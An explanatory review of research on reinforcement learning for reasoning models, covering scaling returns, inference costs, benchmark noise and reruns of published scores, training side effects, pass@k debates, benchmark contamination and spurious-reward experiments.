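*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026), an overview of the literature, reports that studies of RL with verifiable rewards disagree about its returns. Some find that gains in pass rate diminish or stop, others that loss falls as a power law, and others that data quality matters more than quantity.

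In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' run on mathematics and code, the slope on AIME 2024 works out to about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 16.5 for o1 in Ord's analysis. If the 22-point slope held, going from 20% to 80% would take about 550 times as much compute. But the sigmoid fitted to the same run had a ceiling near 46%, and on that curve no amount of compute would get the model to 80%. The slope depends on which part of the curve a chart shows, and Ord does assume that o1's straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve.

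Labs' spending has also shifted toward post-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute on RL as on pretraining. By the end of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about eight times as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. This isn't the ratio for any one model, but it suggests that labs can no longer scale up RL at almost no extra cost.

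Progress continued in 2026, when some of Anthropic's models set records with less than 10^26 FLOP. This favours Epoch AI's expectation that better methods would make up for poor scaling. It is also compatible with Ord's narrower claim about the return on additional compute with a given method. Nobody outside the labs can yet tell how much of the 2026 gains came from better RL algorithms, better environments or better pretraining.

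### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The two sides disagree most about inference. Ord argues that RL mainly helps by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, could use chains of thought about 30 times as long as those of its probable base model, and most of its improvement came from the extra length. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every answer, so having more customers doesn't reduce the cost per answer. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises a similar concern about agents, whose costs may be growing along with the length of the tasks they can do.

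Epoch AI agrees that when more inference can solve a task, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It thinks Ord may even underrate inference by leaving out methods such as sampling many answers and picking the best. It also accepts that the new tasks RL makes possible tend to require long outputs. However, RL can enable tasks that an earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, and for those tasks we cannot calculate how much inference would match a given amount of RL.

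Epoch AI's main objection is that the expense doesn't last. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten the reasoning, and use cheaper hardware. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

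Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range with a more systematic method. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how this cost changed from April 2024 to November 2025, controlling for the score. For the models with the best combinations of price and performance, costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, they fell about half as fast. The token counts came from Epoch AI's benchmark data, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

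The same study also supports Ord. The price of running the newest, best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have improved those scores without directly raising the cost of use. If so, those gains would be a counterexample to Ord's view that most of the benefit comes from longer answers.

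Customers pay less each year for last year's capability, but may pay more if they always want the best model. Together, Ord's and Epoch AI's figures imply that if a GPT-sized improvement takes 1,000 times more inference, costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year would offset the increase in about three to four years. It is uncertain whether costs can keep falling for that long. Epoch AI warns that very small models may never make good agents, that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

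Laber and colleagues gave five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple tasks such as adding long lists of numbers. The larger models used about as many tokens per correct answer as the smaller ones, although doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long before its accuracy fell as far. All five were trained on R1's written solutions, which may be why their answers were similar in length.

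### List prices and actual bills

A falling price per token is a poor measure of what users pay because models differ so much in how many tokens they write. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the list prices of eight models (input plus output price per million tokens) with the total cost of running each model on the same tasks. In the first version, from March 2026, the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). In the May revision, which covered 12 tasks and included agents, the share was 32%.

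In the March data, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price of $3.50, against $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running all nine tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. On one AIME problem, both models gave the right answer by much the same method, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini wrote 12,335. Hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output, accounted for most such differences. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without it, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

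In the largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one knowledge test despite its lower list price, but the researchers had not turned on Haiku's extended thinking. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which was reasoning at high effort, on the same test.

Even the cost of using a single model is hard to predict. The researchers ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case, with GPT-5 Mini, 9.7 times as many. This variation averages out for a company that answers millions of questions, but not for someone paying for one long task.

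How often a model with a lower list price costs more to use depends on the task. *Switchcraft* (2026) tested eight models on tool calling and found that their actual costs followed the order of their list prices, except that the two cheapest swapped places. The average output was only 174 tokens, which left little room for differences in reasoning length to outweigh the price per token.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that stops early and gets the answer wrong therefore looks cheap. A buyer would need the cost per correct answer at each reasoning setting to know which model is better value.

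## Re-evaluations of reported gains under equal conditions

Developers usually test their own models, and each developer uses its own prompts, settings and number of attempts. When other researchers rerun the published models under the same conditions, some of the reported gains disappear and others remain. To interpret those reruns, readers need to know roughly how much a score can vary by chance.

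### Noise in small benchmarks

Suppose a model's true score on some kind of problem is 50%, and a test contains 30 such problems, as AIME does. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically falls from the true value, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. If two equally good models each took a test like this with different questions, a gap of 13 points between them would be unremarkable.

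Part of the error comes from the model, which may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of questions, because these 30 may happen to suit the model better or worse than others of the same kind. If p is the model's chance of solving a given question, then for n questions and K runs

squared standard error = average of p(1 − p) ÷ (n × K) + variance of p ÷ n

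Only the first term contains K, so repeating runs reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions, whereas adding questions reduces both.

If the model has a 50% chance on every question, all the error is randomness, and ten runs cut it from 9.1 points to 2.9. If it always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, every run gives the same score and repeating the test achieves nothing. The table covers a case in between, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%:

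| Questions | Runs | Total attempts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 5.4 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

An average over 64 runs, like DeepSeek's for R1, therefore measures performance precisely on those 30 problems but much less precisely on competition mathematics in general. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the remaining error, since a hard set lowers both scores, but not all of it if the models are good at different things. No amount of testing shows how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again.

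### Rerunning published mathematics models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (April 2025) compared the conditions behind published results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Some developers averaged scores over 64 attempts per problem, while others made only one attempt. Limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

They then measured how much such choices matter, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40. (The paper calls some of these figures standard deviations, but on 30 independent questions a standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the largest must be closer to a full range.) Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by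 up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Scores also fell when the researchers cut answers short or left out the chat format that a model had been trained on.

Hardware appeared to matter too. Across five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and up to 6 for another. If each score was an average of ten runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest scores, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

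For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues reran each model ten times on AIME and AMC and three times on larger tests, with the best settings they could find for that model. Many of the models came from further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's written solutions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
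| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had made robust gains. In their opening chart, they dismiss the other gains for falling within the spread of the starting model's individual runs. That test is too strict because the scores are averages of ten runs, which vary only about a third as much as single runs. FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. A better reason to doubt that the gain is robust is that it shrank to 4.7 points on AIME 2025, while DeepScaleR's fell only from 8.3 to 8.0.

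Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from a base model. One method, LIMR, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 76.5% on MATH500 and from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, however, the trained model scored slightly below the base model. Gains that appear only on older tests may come from leaked test questions. Most of these models also did no better overall than Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. The exception was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which beat the instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks and scored 15.7% to its 7.3% on AIME 2025.

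Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave larger and more consistent gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. But its training solutions came from R1, which gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. The result shows that a small model gains more from training on a strong model's solutions than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, but it provides little evidence about how to train the strong model.

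The advantage of fine-tuning may also be limited to the subject of the training examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 40,000 mathematics solutions. It reached 63.0% on AIME 2024, against 33.1% for the version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, fine-tuning lowered the score from 29.4% to 18.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 35.3%.

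### Published scores against reruns

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made a similar comparison in September 2025. They averaged 32 runs per test, using the same grader and family of prompts for every model. Three of their models also appear in the earlier study, so there are two independent checks on the published AIME 2024 scores:

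| Model | Published | Rerun by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Rerun by Tu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The starting model scored 28.7% in the first set of reruns. Against that baseline, Open-RS3's gain shrinks from 18 points to 1 or 2, and DeepScaleR's from about 14 points to between 8 and 10. The rerun results are much closer to each other than to the published figures.

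Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores across seven models with reruns. Six of the scores rose in the rerun, and the median published score was only 1.3 points above its rerun. The inflation was concentrated on AIME 2024, where six of the seven published scores were above their reruns and the average difference across all seven was 5.2 points. On the other benchmarks, published scores were slightly below the reruns on average.

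Publishing only the best of several results could produce this pattern without any dishonesty. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good versions of a model during training, tests each once on AIME 2024 and publishes the best result. With the run-to-run variation measured for R1-Distill-1.5B, the published score would be about 7 points too high on average. AIME 2024 was the benchmark that most developers watched, and it has few questions.

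Tu and colleagues offer other explanations, including changed prompts and different versions of the test. They also attribute some of the inflation to averaging over many samples, but this can't be right, because averaging makes a score steadier without raising its expected value. Their objection does apply to pass@k. A model that solves every problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%, so comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 can show a large gain even when the two models are equally good.

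### Side effects of training

A model can score higher on accuracy while getting worse in other ways. Tu and colleagues call this an "RLVR tax" and describe three forms of it: overconfidence, worse instruction following, and greater safety and privacy risks from long written reasoning.

For overconfidence, they tested models on factual questions and counted how often each gave no answer. They also compared accuracy on the questions that all models of the same size had attempted:

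| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The 32B model fine-tuned on R1's solutions | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| A 32B model trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model with 90% stated confidence and 30% accuracy has an error of 0.6.

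Reasoning models attempt far more questions than non-reasoning models, which can distort comparisons between them. If a model answered 400 more questions and got 10% of them right, it would add 40 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, but its score would still rise on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

The evidence that reinforcement learning causes the problem is weaker. At 32 billion parameters, nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions had already appeared in the model fine-tuned on R1's solutions. R1 was also better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning made models overconfident.

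Cheng and colleagues tested the other side effects more cleanly, because they measured the same model before and after training it with GRPO on mathematics. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score on one test of refusing harmful requests fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered both scores much more than reinforcement learning did. Qwen's tool use also got worse after GRPO. In one case, the base model made a single correct request to a tool, while the trained model made the same request, then invented further conversation and repeated the call. Google's Gemma-3-12B lost only about one point on each of the two scores after the same GRPO training, and its tool use improved.

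### Whether training adds ability

A rise in pass@1 alone can't show whether a model has gained new abilities or become more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving base models many attempts. They count a problem as within a base model's reach if the model solves it at least once in 128 or 1,024 tries.

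One study compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and settings, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Each model had k attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but as k grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

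For any single problem, a higher chance of success per attempt always gives a higher pass@k. The curves can cross only because training lowers the chance on some problems while raising it on others. Take a base model with a 5% chance on each of two problems, and suppose training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 99.9% |
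| After training | 30% | 50% |

A model with hundreds of tries can guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The same was true of 23 of the 25 problems for the trained model. A similar check on AIME 2024 covered only a handful of problems but also found mostly sound solutions. Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

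Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. They found that training a model to copy a stronger one can add new ways of reasoning.

Tu and colleagues describe several findings that the narrowing isn't inevitable. The ProRL project trained for much longer, periodically reset the reference copy of the model, and reported solutions that its researchers could not obtain by sampling the base model. Its largest gains came on tasks where the base model had struggled. Another group found that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that are already likely, and that extra reward for unlikely correct ones increased the number of theorems a model could prove when given many attempts. A third required valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, and found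 a larger benefit from reinforcement learning than checking answers alone had shown. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no consistent narrowing at up to ten attempts, although DeepScaleR's advantage on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at pass@1 to 0.2 at pass@10.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, has a teacher help the model with them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The teacher supplies the new ideas, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' distinction between learning by practice and learning by copying. The method also gives developers a practical way around the limit of practice alone.

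In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that both outcomes can occur in the same model. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base before and after training on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
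| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Gemma's pass@1024 fell on all three mathematics tests but rose from 16% to 30% on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move boxes to their targets.

The AIME changes are weak evidence in either direction. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 came from two questions. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model never solved either. The rise on AIME 2025 also came from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so a problem can easily seem to become solvable or unsolvable by luck.

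Other changes are too large to be due to chance. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma's successes rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024 attempts. But a version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and code failed every attempt at a programming problem that the base model had solved 375 times. The base model could solve it by sorting the numbers first, while every program the trained model wrote was too slow.

Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that training created a new skill. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can solve more problems just by using a rare but valid strategy more often. They also had a language model classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear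 in the base model's 16 answers. Some of those strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than new, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

For a user, the distinction may matter less than the size of the change. To benefit from a base model's pass@1024, a user must pay for 1,024 attempts and have a reliable way to pick out a correct one. A problem solved once in a thousand attempts before training and in most attempts afterwards is, for practical purposes, newly solvable. The dispute matters more to developers, because a method that only concentrates on existing strategies should eventually stop producing improvements. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show whether frontier labs have reached that point.

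### Getting every answer right

For many uses, a model has to succeed on every attempt, not just one of several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models against this standard on tasks that most people find easy. AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, yet several models failed when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture were not steaming.

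The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family. But they got all four answers right in only 86% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that fall would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get all four answers right in about 89% (0.97⁴) of families. The result of 86% therefore suggests that mistakes are spread over many families rather than concentrated in a few that the models can't solve. Scattered errors are harder to plan around, because a user can't prevent them by avoiding a known type of question. In a task with 20 such steps, a model with a 97% success rate per step would complete every step correctly only 54% of the time.

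Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text, which suggests that longer answers can't make up for misreading a picture.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, and they chose questions where failure would look absurd. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliable models are on simple questions generally, and a random sample of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors. Choosing difficult cases also makes the test better at separating models whose scores on ordinary questions are almost identical.

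### Why a score needs an inference budget

All of these results depend on how much computation a model may use per question. For early reasoning models, the training budget set a natural limit, since a model trained on answers of up to 100,000 tokens gained little from being allowed a million at test time. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that this was true of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but that over the past year labs have begun to build models that keep improving well past their training budgets, at least in some domains.

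Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and defines it relative to a level of compute per task, N. In training, 99% of all compute goes to tasks that each use N or less. This definition prevents a single enormous training task from raising the limit. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope p measures how much of the earlier trend continues beyond N:

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

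Here C is the compute used on the task and f is the curve fitted to results up to N. Suppose a model scores 40% at N, and the curve predicts 60% at ten times N. The slope is 0.5 if the model scores 50% at ten times N, and zero if it stays at 40%.

When a model's score keeps rising with the budget per task, a result at one budget doesn't show how well the model would do at a higher one. One model may outscore another at $1 per task but trail it at $100. The problem is most serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because an evaluator might stop at a budget that a determined attacker would exceed. A failure at that budget can't establish that the model lacks the capability. Tillman acknowledges that outsiders also can't measure extrapolation directly, because labs don't publish how much compute they used per training task.

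A budget also needs to be judged against the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs rise when models use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same work, but also when they take on longer tasks. Spending $100 on a task that takes a person five minutes is very different from spending $100 on one that takes a week.

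*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of the runs that compared settings. A fair comparison should therefore report results at several reasoning budgets instead of assuming that the largest will give a model's best score.

### What large evaluations cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) attempts to test agents under common conditions. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

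More recent figures vary widely with the task:

| Evaluation | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| One agent on eight HAL benchmarks | $800 (median) |
| One pass of SWE-bench Verified | Several hundred dollars |
| One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal | More than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models |
| One pass of GAIA with a frontier model | Up to $2,829, before discounts for reused text |

The first figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 HAL runs. The SWE-bench figures, for two sets of software engineering tasks, come from *EarlyEval* (2026). The price for GAIA, a test of web research, comes from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

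These prices are for a single run, and the mathematics reruns showed why one run may not be enough. Running HAL's original tests ten times would cost about $400,000, roughly twice what DeepSeek calculated for training R1-Zero. Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks, and HAL uses a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. But at a true score of 50%, one run on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

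The scaffold affects both the cost of an evaluation and the score. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 set of tests in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) website reports that, on HAL's test of reproducing scientific papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with the company's own Claude Code than with the scaffold HAL had used. The original score had therefore reflected the scaffold's limits as well as the model's. After also correcting some grading errors, the HAL team declared the benchmark solved.

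Even the recorded costs aren't always comparable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated them for 58,197 HAL task records because inconsistent accounting had distorted comparisons between agents. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so a later rerun may not test the same model. HAL has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the Princeton team has paused adding new models to the leaderboard.

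## Experiments on benchmark contamination

Rerunning models under equal conditions can't correct for test questions that were in a model's training data. In the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues, some gains appeared only on the older AIME test, which may be due to leaked questions or to chance. Other researchers have studied leaks directly, by checking what models have memorized and by adding test questions to training data.

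### How test questions enter training

In pretraining, contamination is usually accidental. A developer's web crawler collects a page where someone has posted a benchmark and its solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer may include benchmark questions among the worked examples, carelessly or on purpose. In RL, the training problems may come from a collection that overlaps with the benchmark.

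Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, explain why contamination leaves different traces in RL than in earlier training. Pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability of the exact text the model trains on. A model that gives each token of a 20-token sentence a 30% chance would reproduce the sentence about once in 29 billion attempts. At 95% per token, it would do so in more than one of every three attempts. RL gives the model no text to copy, so a leaked problem may leave only a tendency to solve that problem in one particular way.

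The effect on scores also depends on the stage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reasoning examples, then trained some copies further with GRPO. For the contaminated versions, they added half of the questions from six benchmarks. In fine-tuning, these came with worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives average pass@1:

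| Fine-tuning data | RL data | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | No RL | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Clean plus test questions | No RL | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | Clean plus test questions | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Clean plus test questions | Clean | 45.6% | 41.7% |

Including test questions in the fine-tuning data raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points and Llama's by 7.4. Including them in the RL data changed the scores by −0.8 and +2.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't reveal the answer, so RL can only reinforce answers the model has already produced. But these RL runs were short, and a longer run might have a larger effect.

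### Completing half-shown questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether benchmark questions had leaked into pretraining data by having models complete the questions from their opening words. One MATH500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and solved it. Llama 3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors.

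The next table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

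Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

A model can sometimes complete a question exactly without having memorized it. With 80% of the question visible, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, which are newer than the model, presumably because the missing words were easy to guess. With 60% visible it completed none of them, so guessing can't explain Qwen's 54.6% on MATH500. Minerva doesn't fit the pattern of old and new tests, because it dates from 2022 and Qwen reproduced almost none of it. The method also detects only exact wording, so it would miss a model trained on paraphrased questions.

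Wu and colleagues then built a test that could not have leaked. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes of them, into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. Many answers have long decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be 0. They used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer and b the correct one:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

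If the correct answer is 8,586.0004, an answer of 8,586 gets a reward of almost 1. An answer of 8,600 gets about 0.5, because it loses the half of the reward for absolute accuracy but almost none of the half for relative accuracy.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

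### Why random rewards raised scores

Wu and colleagues were responding to a surprising result from June 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500:

| Attempts that earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
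| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half of all attempts | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

The random and wrong rewards usually failed to help Llama or OLMo, a family of models with open training data.

Random rewards can change a model's behaviour because of GRPO's clipping rule. They push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel on average. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% has a band from 40% to 60%, and the rule creates a pull back towards the band from either side. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible for a probability. Only the lower limit takes effect, so the model drifts towards tokens that it already gives a high probability.

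Wu and colleagues think Qwen already favoured remembered answers. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code and predicts its output without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen's MATH500 answers contained Python. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with Python to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the increase in Python use alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

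Two other results favour the habit explanation. When the researchers made Qwen begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, its score rose to 64.4% without any training. Qwen also stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorized answer wrong. The AIME results favour contamination. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 all rewards except those for correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Some of that difference may be noise, because each test has so few questions.

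Part of the gain may be due to the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when questions are in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without that format.

The dispute has narrowed since then. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues agree that gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability. In the version for the ICML 2026 conference, they recommend spurious-reward baselines as a control. If a new training method barely outperforms random rewards on a given model, the model may be learning very little from the method's reward.

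Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is complete. They calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to act as a learning signal, and report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced. However, their experiments relied mainly on MATH500, so the results are less informative about uncontaminated tests.

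*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the leak explanation for Qwen. It reports the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and none in Llama or OLMo. But it selected Minerva as one of its two main cases of contamination because random rewards had changed the Minerva score so much. Wu and colleagues' completion test found almost no memorization of Minerva, so a gain from random rewards is by itself poor evidence of a leak.

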